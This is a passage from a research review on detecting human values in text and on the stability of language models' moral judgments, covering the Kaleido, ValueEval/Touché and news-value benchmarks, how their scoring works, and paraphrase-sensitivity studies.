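Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, used Kaleido to choose between chatbot responses. The aim was to find the response that best matched a target profile, such as high on care and low on authority, according to labels from three crowdworkers per response. They reduced Kaleido's valence to one number,

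score = P(supports) + 0.5 × P(either)

and picked the response whose scores were closest to the target. This did only marginally better than choosing at random.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the score leaves out relevance. If loyalty has nothing to do with a response, its reference label is 0.5, the middle of the scale. Kaleido still has to give loyalty a valence, and nothing makes that valence close to 0.5. The task was also hard for the other methods. The best of them, which prompted a general-purpose model with solved examples, reached about 59% on this dataset.

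Values were more useful when they came from people. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour, along with 51,776 verdicts and the reasons given for them. They used Kaleido to extract values from the reasons and merged 3,783 overlapping phrases into 60 values, which removed most of the near-duplicates. Then they gave language models value profiles sampled from the values people tend to cite on each topic, and asked the models for a verdict.

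Without value profiles, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a panel of models differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average. With them, the average gap fell to 8 points. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 points to 5. Varied profiles produce varied answers, which would narrow the gap on divisive dilemmas even if the values were uninformative. But profiles built from six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, so the specific values probably matter. The language model itself weighs the values against each other. Russo and colleagues estimated the profiles from reasons in the same dataset, so the gain may be smaller on dilemmas from elsewhere.

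## Shared tasks on detecting values in arguments and political texts

In the ValueEval shared tasks, the organisers publish labelled training examples, keep the test labels secret, and score every team's predictions on the test set. This avoids a weakness of many comparisons described so far, in which one group built a system, chose its competitors and ran the test. People, rather than a language model, assigned the labels.

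### From an argument to a set of values

The series builds on a dataset from 2022. *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 5,270 arguments from Africa, China, India and the United States, on which the first classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.25. For the 2023 competition, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments, and 39 teams submitted predictions.

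People wrote most of the arguments (7,368) for a crowdsourcing project on 71 topics controversial in the US. Others come from an EU platform for citizens' proposals and an Indian website that prepares people for group discussions. The organisers put all arguments with the same conclusion into the same part of the data. This prevents dozens of arguments about economic sanctions from being split between the training and test data, as examples about stolen bread probably were with Kaleido.

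Each argument has a conclusion, a stance (for or against) and a premise. One argument is against the conclusion that we should end the use of economic sanctions, on the premise that sanctions provide security and ensure fair treatment of citizens. Crowdworkers labelled the arguments for 54 values, such as being just, which the organisers grouped into 20 categories, the 19 refined Schwartz values plus objectivity. The correct categories for the sanctions argument are "security: societal" and "universalism: concern", the second of which includes justice. A system answers yes or no for each category. If it returns "security: societal" and "power: dominance", because sanctions put pressure on another government, it gets the first right, wrongly includes the second and misses "universalism: concern".

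The labels name the values that an argument draws on, but not whether the action supports or opposes them. A reader can often infer this from the stance. The sanctions argument is against ending sanctions and appeals to security, so its author must think that ending them would oppose security. But this inference sometimes fails. Another argument is against a crackdown on unreasonably high incomes, on the grounds that regulating income is useless if income isn't the key to a person's standard of living. Its labels are "security: personal" and "universalism: concern", but its author claims only that the crackdown would achieve nothing, not that it would harm either value.

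Concessions cause a similar problem. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of someone who argues that social media is good for us because it fosters free speech, though it might make people less polite. This person favours social media, but politeness counts against it. If annotators labelled both free speech and politeness, the shortcut would get the direction of politeness wrong.

### Results of the 2023 competition

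Kiesel and colleagues compute what they call macro F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over the categories and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, rather than by averaging the categories' F1 scores. Suppose a system has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 on one category, and 0.2 and 0.6 on another. Its F1 scores are 0.53 and 0.30, which average 0.42. The organisers' formula gives 0.50, because precision and recall both average 0.5. Their formula never gives a lower score than averaging the F1 scores, which matters for comparisons with later studies.

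The best team achieved an F1 score of 0.56. A baseline built on BERT, an older, fairly small language model that researchers often train to classify text, scored 0.42, and answering yes to everything scored 0.26. Always answering yes gives a recall of 1, so its F1 of 0.26 implies an average precision of about 0.15. The average category therefore applies to about 15% of the test arguments, which is roughly three categories per argument.

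The winning team, code-named Adam Smith, trained twelve models and averaged their predictions. The models were all versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT. The team then applied a single threshold, chosen on held-out data, to all 20 categories.

Some categories were far easier than others. The best score for "universalism: nature" was 0.87, while no team scored above 0.39 on stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. The teams also differed in which values they found. Across each team's best run, fewer than 1% of the correct pairs of argument and category appear in every run, and 6% appear in none. Even so, combining the teams' predictions by vote did not beat the winner, because requiring fewer votes found more values but added about as many false positives.

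The organisers also tested the systems on sources absent from the training data, including 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, an Islamic religious text, and 80 from New York Times articles about the pandemic. The winning system's score fell to 0.40 on the religious text and 0.27 on the newspaper articles. Its lead over BERT shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 on the newspaper arguments, though 80 arguments are too few to measure the gap precisely.

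### Sentences from news and manifestos

The 2024 edition replaced arguments with whole documents. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,648 texts in nine languages, published between 2019 and 2023 and split into 74,231 sentences. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that the texts include 2,354 news articles and 294 political manifestos. More than 70 value scholars marked passages, chose from the 19 Schwartz values, and recorded whether each passage presents the value as attained or constrained. Their initial agreement was modest (alpha 0.55), so a leader for each language discussed disagreements with the annotators and settled on one set of labels.

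About half of the sentences contain no value. "Security: societal" is the most common value, in 8.6% of sentences, and humility is the least common, in 0.2%. The share of sentences with at least one value ranges from 30% in French to 86% in Hebrew. Some of this variation may reflect the texts, but Legkas and colleagues attribute part of it to different styles of annotation.

Applying the definitions takes some interpretation. In Touché, a sentence about budgets or costs refers to "power: resources" only if the money is an essential part of the sentence and serves as a motive or justification, as when a writer complains about "out of control" costs. Protecting a vulnerable group counts as "security: societal" if the motive is to prevent danger, and as "universalism: concern" if the motive is empathy or justice. A sentence such as "We must protect single mothers from poverty" could fit either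 value, because it doesn't state the motive.

The labels are stored in a table with one row per sentence and 38 columns for the values, two for each of the 19. Yeste and Rosso quote a simple example from the annotation guidelines, "We need to do more to protect the environment." Its label is "universalism: nature", attained. The environment is not yet safe, but a call to protect it counts as attained because the label also covers what should be fulfilled. Here is that row with an invented prediction beside it:

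| Column | Reference label | System's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism: nature, attained | 1 | 0.5 |
| Universalism: nature, constrained | 0 | 0.2 |
| Security: societal, attained | 0 | 0.4 |
| Security: societal, constrained | 0 | 0.2 |
| The other 34 columns | 0 | 0 |

To score whether a system names the right values, the organisers add up its two numbers for each value and count the value as named if the total is above 0.5. Nature gets 0.7 and security 0.6, so the system correctly names nature and wrongly names security. To score the choice between attained and constrained, the organisers look only at values in the reference label, here just nature, and take the larger of the two numbers as the system's answer. The system correctly chose "attained", and its mistake about security doesn't affect this score.

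Conversely, if the system had given nature 0.10 and 0.05, it would have missed the value but still received credit for choosing "attained". Both columns contain 0.5 if annotators couldn't tell whether a value was attained or constrained. This is closest to ValuePrism's "either", but it occurs in only 0.2% of cases.

### How the 2024 winner works

The team Hierocles of Alexandria was best at naming values. Legkas and colleagues, who built the system, reasoned that the annotators had read the whole text, so a system given one sentence at a time lacks information the annotators had. Their system therefore also takes the two preceding sentences as input, each followed by a tag for the values it contains.

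One example comes from an article about Hispanic voters in the US. A sentence tagged "security: societal" quotes someone as saying that the Democratic Party has become so extreme that it scares some of these voters. The next sentence, tagged "self-direction: action", says that many are turning away from the party. The sentence to be classified begins with "They" and contrasts "their conservative values" with what the media tell them. Without the earlier sentences, a reader wouldn't know who "they" are.

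During training, the tags for the earlier sentences are the annotators' labels, but during testing they are the system's own predictions, so a mistake in one sentence can cause a mistake in the next.

The system also has a separate final stage for each language, so its predictions can reflect that Hebrew annotators marked values much more often than French annotators did. Legkas and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each value, choosing the one between 0.1 and 0.95 that gave the best F1 on validation data.

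### Naming a value and choosing its direction

Here are the results for some of the teams and baselines:

| System | Naming the values | Attained or constrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierocles of Alexandria | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Edward Said | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Erich Fromm (GPT-4o, without training) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| BERT baseline | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Random guessing | 0.06 | 0.52 |

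Choosing between attained and constrained looks much easier than detecting a value, as Kiesel and colleagues expected of a question with two answers. But the gap between 0.39 and 0.83 exaggerates the difference, because the two tasks have different random baselines. The average value occurs in only about 3% of sentences, so a detection system that answers yes at random half the time has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of about 0.03, which gives the 0.06 in the table.

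The random-guessing score of 0.52 is too low a baseline for judging whether a value is attained or constrained. The Erich Fromm team did not attempt this part and still scored 0.70. Under the task's instructions, such teams leave the "constrained" numbers at zero, which amounts to answering "attained" nearly every time. If "attained" is correct in 54% of cases and counts as the positive answer, always choosing it gives an F1 of 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or 0.70, and random guessing gives 0.52, both of which match the table. The best systems score about 0.13 above the Erich Fromm team and only 0.02 above the BERT baseline. Most teams concentrated on naming values, so there is probably room for improvement.

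Multiplying 0.39 by 0.83 does not give a valid estimate of how often a system gets both the value and its direction right. F1 scores are not probabilities, and the 0.83 covers every value in the reference labels, including those the system failed to name. If the values a system finds are the ones with the clearest direction, it will choose the direction correctly more often for them than for the rest. The two best scores also belong to different teams. The team that was best at naming values scored 0.77 on direction, below the BERT baseline.

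The winner's scores for single values range from 0.63 for "universalism: nature" to 0 for humility, which appears in only 31 test sentences. Rarity explains only part of this variation. Yeste and Rosso trained their own model on the same data and found a rank correlation of 0.59 between how common a value is and how well the model detects it. Nature and tradition are both rare, at 2.0% and 1.4% of sentences, yet the model detected them best. Texts about them use distinctive words, such as "climate" or "heritage". "Self-direction: action" is more common, at 3.5%, but has no such vocabulary, and the model scored only 0.22 on it. More labelled sentences would probably improve detection of humility but might do little for self-direction.

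The Erich Fromm team used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and gave it definitions of the values but no training examples. It did badly on several common values but had the best score of all teams on humility, at 0.15. This makes sense, since a model that relies on a definition doesn't need many examples of a rare value. The team also allowed it only one value per sentence, which limited its recall.

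### A detector moved to new texts

Kiesel and colleagues also ran the Adam Smith system, the 2023 winner, on the 2024 sentences without retraining it. It scored 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a BERT baseline trained on the new data. In 2023 it had scored 0.56, compared with 0.42 for BERT.

F1 drops when values are rarer, so the fall from 0.56 to 0.20 isn't a fair measure of how much worse the system became. For example, a detector might find 60% of the texts with a value and wrongly flag 5% of those without it. If the value occurs in 15% of texts, as in the 2023 test, the detector's precision is 0.68 and its F1 is 0.64. If the value occurs in 3%, as in 2024, the same error rates give a precision of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.37.

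The comparison with BERT is more informative because both systems were tested on the same sentences. The organisers note that the Adam Smith system was not retrained, and that some values, such as "self-direction: thought" and "security: personal", are probably expressed very differently in news and manifestos than in short arguments. They conclude that value detectors are not yet robust across genres. This seems right, and the 2023 results on newspaper arguments already supported it.

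However, the threshold may explain part of the loss. The Adam Smith team chose it for arguments with about three categories each, whereas few of the 2024 sentences have more than one value. Choosing a new threshold would have required only a small labelled sample and might have recovered some of the loss. The test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from failing to recognise values and how much from using an unsuitable threshold.

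Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a detector on a new kind of text. A simple model trained on data from the right genre did better than an ensemble of twelve stronger models trained without it.

### Thresholds and a first filter for any value

In three studies from 2026, Yeste and Rosso try to improve detection on the 2024 data. They use the English translations and only hardware that a single researcher could afford. They report the plain average of the F1 scores for the 19 values.

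In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the largest gain comes from lowering the probability threshold for predicting that a value is present. A DeBERTa model scores 0.282 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.315 with a threshold of about 0.30, chosen on validation data. A model trained on rare values seldom assigns them a high probability, so a threshold of 0.5 misses many of them. The gain appeared in all three training runs, and a RoBERTa model gained more (0.043).

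Adding the two preceding sentences and their values, the main idea of the 2024 winner, gave 0.317. The difference from 0.315 is within the variation between training runs. The winner also used a much larger model and tuned thresholds, so its lead doesn't show that the preceding sentences helped. Combining three models gave the study's best score, 0.332.

Because half of the sentences contain no value, the study also tests a two-step approach, in which a system first detects whether a sentence contains any value and looks for specific values only if the answer is yes. The first step reached an F1 of 0.73. This is only slightly above the 0.67 that always answering yes would score, since 51% of the test sentences contain a value.

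Adding this filter lowered the score for the 19 values from 0.316 to 0.302 when both systems used the same extra features. If the filter wrongly rejects a sentence, the second model can't recover the values in it. The second model was also trained only on sentences that contain a value, so it may too often predict one when the filter lets through a sentence that has none.

### Using the broad groups as gates

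Another possibility is to use the structure of Schwartz's circle. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso first detect broad groups of values, such as openness to change or conservation. If the model doesn't find conservation in a sentence, the system can't return tradition for that sentence, however confident it was about tradition. The study uses eight overlapping groups, and some of them cover about half of the circle. The table gives the best F1 on the values in each group with and without such a gate:

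| Group | Number of values | Without gate | With gate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 11 | 0.286 | 0.271 | −0.015 |
| Self-protection | 10 | 0.321 | 0.306 | −0.015 |
| Social focus | 10 | 0.330 | 0.326 | −0.004 |
| Personal focus | 9 | 0.305 | 0.287 | −0.018 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 0.240 | 0.235 | −0.005 |
| Conservation | 7 | 0.301 | 0.297 | −0.004 |
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 0.302 | 0.307 | +0.005 |
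| Self-enhancement | 5 | 0.338 | 0.320 | −0.018 |

The gate lowered the score in seven of the eight groups and raised it in the other. Four of the decreases are statistically significant, each at least 0.015, but the increase isn't. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

The losses follow from how a gate works. For a value v, the system now finds a true case only if the value model detects it and the gate is open:

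recall with gate = P(model detects v and gate is open | v is present) ≤ recall without gate

A gate can therefore never raise recall, and it helps only if precision rises enough to make up for any lost recall. Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 sentences about tradition with a precision of 0.30, which gives an F1 of 0.375. If the gate blocks 10 of those 50, recall falls to 0.40, and precision has to rise to 0.35 to keep the same F1. The gates are also unreliable. The best detector for openness to change reached an F1 of only 0.34, and the one for conservation reached 0.50.

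In the study, the score for growth and self-protection on the full test set was 0.58 with or without the filter for any value in front of the group detectors. The validation score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 with the filter, but the researchers calculated the 0.77 only on sentences that passed it, which excluded many of the sentences where a false alarm is possible.

### Decoding with the geometry of the circle

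A gate is a hard rule, so one wrong answer rules out everything behind it. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), Yeste and Rosso use the circle more gently. They place the 19 values at equal distances around it and number them in order. The distance between values i and j is

d(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

This is 0 for a value and itself, and 18/19 for values as far apart as possible. Two values at most two steps apart count as neighbours, and two values at least eight steps apart count as opposites.

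An ordinary model first produces a probability for each value, and a decoder then chooses the best set of values as a whole. Each value contributes its margin, which is how far its probability lies above its threshold in log-odds. The decoder adds at most 0.1 for each pair of neighbours in the set and subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposites.

Suppose the model assigns a high probability to "power: dominance" and a probability of 0.33 to "universalism: concern", just above a threshold of 0.30. Keeping universalism would add its margin of about 0.14 but incur a penalty of 0.2 because it lies opposite power, so the decoder drops it. At a probability of 0.40, the margin would be about 0.44 and universalism would stay. The penalty changes the result only in close cases, which is sensible because a politician can appeal to power and justice in the same sentence.

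The decoder raised F1 from 0.2934 to 0.2943, which is not a significant gain, and changed the answer for only 2.5% of test sentences. A large effect was unlikely because the decoder adjusts how values combine, and only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences have more than one value.

The predicted sets became more consistent with Schwartz's circle of values, though not measurably more accurate. The researchers measured consistency with a combined cost that counts, among other things, false alarms on the opposite side of the circle from every correct value. The cost fell from 0.563 to 0.548, while a decoder with the values in random order left it almost unchanged. The drop is partly to be expected, because the decoder penalises the same kind of combination as the cost.

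Using the circle during training did no better. A penalty for placing probability far from the correct values gave an F1 of 0.2958, compared with 0.2949 when the circle was random. Giving partial credit to nearby values in the training labels lowered the score to 0.165.

In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the best system confused neighbouring values on the circle more often than distant ones, after correction for how common each value is, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Typical confusions were between stimulation and hedonism, and between "universalism: concern" and "universalism: tolerance". A decoder that rewards neighbours can't do much about such errors, because the wrong value is close to the right one.

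### The best score on the 2024 data

None of these studies beats the 2024 winner. The comparison needs some care, because the winner's 0.39 isn't a plain average. The organisers describe it as standard macro F1, but the winner's published scores for the 19 values average 0.364, so they evidently kept their formula from 2023. The third column of the table gives the plain average for each system:

| System | Organisers' formula | Plain average |
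| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 winner, original languages | 0.39 | 0.364 |
| Same team, best run on English translations | 0.37 | 0.364 |
| Three models combined (2026) | – | 0.332 |
| One model with a tuned threshold (2026) | – | 0.315 |
| Filter for any value (2026) | – | 0.302 |
| Geometric decoder (2026) | – | 0.294 |

Yeste and Rosso give 0.28, the score of their own earlier system, as the best official result on the English translations. However, the organisers' full list of runs includes several English ones at 0.37 from the winner, Hierocles of Alexandria. Yeste and Rosso's later score of 0.332 improves on their earlier system but not on the best English one. Hardware explains at least part of the difference, since they used one graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and the winner used two with 80 gigabytes each.

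Translation doesn't seem to lower scores. Yeste and Rosso's tuned model reached an F1 of 0.320 on translated sentences and 0.254 on sentences originally in English. The English texts contain far fewer values, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. The gap disappeared when they compared translated and English sentences with the same mix of values.

Prompted language models did worse than the trained ones. Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) scored 0.238 with 20 solved examples and a filter, and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) scored 0.243 with definitions alone. GPT-4o's scores in the competition averaged 0.23. All three models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about what current models could do on the same sentences.

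## How judgments change with the situation and the surrounding text

A model that judges values in context should change its judgment when a relevant fact changes and keep it when only the wording changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) set the same two requirements for moral verdicts in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Suppose someone tells a reassuring lie about a mole, and a second version of the situation adds that the mole looks worrying. The judgment about health should change, but the judgment about honesty should stay the same, because the lie opposes honesty in both versions. If the second version only rephrases the first, the judgment should stay the same for every value.

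A good test has to check both that a model's judgment stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when the relevant facts do, because either requirement is easy to meet alone. A model that always answers "opposes" will pass the first check, and one that changes its answer after every edit will seldom fail the second.

It also has to separate facts from wording, which isn't always possible. "Leticia gives Marco a kiss" states the same fact as "Leticia kisses Marco", but "Leticia plants a kiss on Marco" suggests that he had little say in it.

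### Three versions of a kiss

Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido the situation "Leticia kisses Marco" and two longer versions, one adding that Marco doesn't agree and the other that he is sick. Kaleido rates affection and consent as relevant to all three. In the plain version, consent could support or oppose the kiss, since the description leaves out whether Marco wants it. When he doesn't agree, consent opposes the kiss. When he is sick, consent could again support or oppose the kiss, but health, which normally has little to do with kissing, becomes relevant and opposes it.

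Sorensen and colleagues call this experiment qualitative. They say that they did not cherry-pick the example and that Kaleido behaved the same way on other variations they tried, but they don't give a success rate.

The example is also fairly easy, because each added clause nearly names the value it affects. "Doesn't agree" nearly defines missing consent, and "sick" is an obvious cue for health. "Leticia kisses Marco, who turns his face away" would be a harder test, since the model would have to infer that he objects. None of the three versions just rewords another, so the example doesn't test whether Kaleido keeps its answer when the facts stay the same.

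### The same dilemma in different words

Larger tests exist for overall verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers also changed the instructions without changing the posts.

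| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (disagreement among three repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| New point of view, such as third person instead of first | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

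van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within the models' ordinary inconsistency. This is probably too generous. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which any of three runs differed from the others, whereas the rates for edits count how often a single run differs from the model's usual verdict. Without any edit, a single run would differ less often, in perhaps 3% to 6% of cases. Small edits therefore probably do change some verdicts, though not many.

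The effect of point of view is much larger, but the rewriting changed more than the grammar. In one example, the narrator's ex gave them a gaming chair because they needed one, and after the breakup told them to keep it. The printed third-person version omits both the need and the breakup, which could matter when deciding whether the narrator should return the chair. The first-person version replaces the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?", and a person can be at fault without being an asshole. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and found that all preserved the core conflict, but a rewrite can preserve the conflict and still lose a relevant detail. Some of the 24.3% may therefore be reasonable responses to changed facts.

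The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because they come from 100 posts that the researchers chose so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among the four ways of assigning fault. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of unstable cases, so the comparison doesn't establish that instructions matter more than content. Still, moving the same instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on these posts and 11% of Claude's, even though the move adds no moral information.

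Changing one sentence in a post was enough to change the majority verdict. The narrator's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine, and when she asks for a cup of Earl Grey, he tries to talk her out of it. When the post ended with him asking whether he was wrong to do this, three of the four models blamed no one. After Gemini replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

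His confidence may be weak evidence about how he treats her, but it hardly changes which values are at stake. In both versions, her health supports talking her out of the tea and her autonomy opposes it. The models may have recognised both values each time and weighed them differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recorded verdicts, not the relevance and valence of each value, so a changed verdict doesn't show which step changed. They also found that verdicts were more likely to flip on posts where a model's verdicts already varied across repeated runs. This fits the idea that small changes can easily reverse a verdict when the values are closely balanced, even if the model judges each value consistently.

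### Rising stakes and added permissions

Libert and colleagues tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and varied both wording and facts in the same experiment. In each of three scenarios, the model works as an agent and must either act or hold back. In one, it can recommend a more expensive smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because of the cost.

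The researchers wrote five paraphrases of every scenario and combined each with five levels of stakes. For example, the extra cost of the smart-home plan rises from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times and recorded how often the model took the action.

Paraphrasing that kept the facts the same changed this rate by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between paraphrases in at least one scenario. Chance can't explain gaps this large, because with 100 runs each rate has a standard error of at most 5 points. These are each model's largest gaps, so the typical gap is smaller.

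The response to stakes was more orderly. If p₁ to p₅ are the rates at the five levels, averaged over the paraphrases, the researchers measure

M = |p₅ − p₁| / (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|)

with a correction for noise. A model with rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 moves by 1.0 in total but ends only 0.6 from where it began, so M is 0.6. A model that only ever moves in one direction gets 1. Of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, only five scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the smart-home plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest.

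But a model that ignores the stakes also gets an M of 1, because its answers never reverse direction. A high M therefore shows that a model's answers don't keep reversing direction, but it doesn't show that the model responds to the facts.

Adding a fact that settles the dilemma is a better test of whether a model responds to facts. In another scenario, a customer of a financial service asks how it uses their data, and the agent can either answer or link to the online policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered, which is defensible. In half of the extra runs with an added fact, the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer preferred to read the policy online, so linking was clearly better. Claude's score implies that it made the better choice in about 71% of all the extra runs. If it always answered when answering was better, it linked only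 about 43% of the time when it should have. GPT-5.4 made the better choice in essentially all of these runs, although its answers to the unsettled version were unstable. Stable answers can therefore result from ignoring new facts, including decisive ones that a less stable model responds to.

Three scenarios are too few to support broad claims about these models, and the test measures what the models do rather than how they label values. Still, it suggests an easy precaution when using a model as a judge, which is to ask about the same situation in several wordings and distrust the answer if it varies.

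### A sentence, a window or a whole document

When the task is to label a sentence from a news article, the relevant facts may be in other sentences. The winner of the 2024 ValueEval task used the preceding sentences for this reason, but it differed from its competitors in too many ways to show how much they helped. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso vary the context separately. Each model labels one sentence from the 2024 data and sees only that sentence, a window with up to two sentences on either side, or the document. (The trained models see as much of the document as fits around the sentence.)

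In half of the tests, the model also sees two short passages about values. A search program picks the two closest in meaning to the input from a collection of 58 definitions, guidelines and comparisons. One passage, for instance, explains how "security: personal" differs from "security: societal".

The two DeBERTa models were trained on the task. The other three are general-purpose models that received one-line definitions of the values but no examples. Each cell gives macro F1 without and with the extra passages:

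| Model | Sentence | Window | Document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa base | 0.260 / 0.273 | 0.280 / 0.301 | 0.285 / 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.242 / 0.258 | 0.207 / 0.231 | 0.280 / 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 0.198 / 0.219 | 0.194 / 0.217 | 0.181 / 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 / 0.241 | 0.193 / 0.218 | 0.171 / 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 / 0.236 | 0.216 / 0.241 | 0.202 / 0.220 |

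Without the passages, adding the document raises the trained models' scores by 0.025 and 0.038, lowers Qwen's by 0.044 and Gemma's by 0.017, and makes little difference to Mistral's. The window adds only four sentences, but it lowers the score of the larger DeBERTa model by 0.035, even though that model benefits from a whole document. The reason is unclear, but something in the training may be responsible.

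The trained models' best score in the table, 0.314, is about the same as the 0.315 that Yeste and Rosso reported for an earlier DeBERTa model with a tuned threshold and no surrounding text. Context clearly helps in this experiment, but part of the gain may only make up for a weaker starting point.

For the smaller DeBERTa model, the document helps most with hedonism (+0.100), face (+0.089) and tradition (+0.086). The gain for face makes sense because a sentence like "The minister said the meeting had gone as planned" is a plain report on its own, but may be an attempt to protect the minister's public image when it follows a paragraph about a scandal. "Universalism: nature", which is often recognizable from distinctive words, gains only 0.017. Only "self-direction: thought" gets worse, by a negligible 0.003.

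Adding surrounding text can make a model's judgments less accurate, because most of that text is not about the target sentence. The average document has 28 sentences and about 16 labels, but many of its sentences have none. A model that labels the article's topic instead of the target sentence will therefore produce many false positives. Training can teach a model how much weight to give the surrounding text, but a model that works only from instructions doesn't get that training.

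Even when the document helps, it changes many answers for a small gain in accuracy. Giving the smaller DeBERTa model the document changed its labels for 52.8% of the sentences. Of these changes, 25% turned a wrong set of labels into an exactly right one, 18% did the reverse, and the rest replaced one wrong set with another. The share of sentences with exactly the right labels therefore rose by only about 4 percentage points.

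The passages about values raised every model's score in every context, by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced them with random passages from the same collection. Random passages helped Gemma little or not at all, so its improvement depended on passages that suited the sentence. When the smaller DeBERTa model was given the document, random passages raised its score from 0.285 to 0.311, almost as much as the selected ones did. DeBERTa apparently learned from seeing the definitions repeatedly during training.

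Selected passages can also mislead the model. In one article, a minister argues that sustaining living standards requires immigration. Given the document and passages about "security: societal", the model correctly changed its label from "benevolence: caring" to "security: societal". In the same article, a commissioner concedes that irregular arrivals need better handling. The model correctly labeled this "conformity: rules" without the passages, but with them it wrongly added "security: societal".

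These scores measure only whether a model finds the right value. Yeste and Rosso merged the attained and constrained labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether context helps a model tell if a value is attained or constrained.

### Whose action is it?

Direction is harder to define in news than in ValuePrism. A ValuePrism situation usually describes one action, but a news article may report several, by people working against each other. Whether "the action" supports safety then depends on whose action is meant, so J needs the actor as a third input.

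Wang and colleagues built their news benchmark around this dependence on context. They split 2,865 English articles into single events and groups of related events, kept the full text as a third level, and identified the main actors. Each label combines a passage at one of these levels, an actor, one of 54 values and a direction. The direction is "aligned" if what the article reports about the actor fits the value and "contradictory" if it goes against it.

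One of the articles reports an attack at the Paris police headquarters. A man stabs several colleagues, killing some of them, and the police shoot him. The authorities then seal off the area and open an investigation. The attacker's actions contradict the values of having a safe country, a stable society and good health. The actions of the institutions that respond align with being responsible, courageous and just. Within the same article, the stabbing threatens safety and sealing off the area protects it. The presence of violence doesn't determine whether an action supports or opposes a value, because both the attacker and the police use it.

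Models produced most of the 168,061 labels:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner each proposed labels. The researchers kept those on which all three agreed, which make up 46.4% of the final set.
2. Three other models answered yes or no to each remaining proposal. Three yeses confirmed a label (44.7% of the final set), and three noes removed it.
3. Where those models disagreed, people decided, and a label stayed only if all the annotators accepted it (9.0%).

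Five students later checked a sample of 285 items and found the value and direction correct in about 84% of them. Roughly one label in six may therefore be wrong or doubtful, so a small difference between models may not mean much.

The table shows some of the baseline results on the 54 values. Micro F1 pools all the labels, so common values count more than rare ones.

| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
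| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), trained on the benchmark | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), without training | 13.0 | 5.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly leads Claude Opus 4.5 among the models not trained on this task, but it also helped write the reference answers and proposed every label from the first step. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better judge. After training, the small Llama model scores higher than both, probably in part because it learns which values the labels tend to include and how many to give.

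The nine commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested rarely named the right value with the wrong direction, with error rates of 1.1% to 2.7%. About a quarter of the test labels are "contradictory", so a model that always answered "aligned" would do much worse. As in ValueEval, finding the right values is harder than judging their direction.

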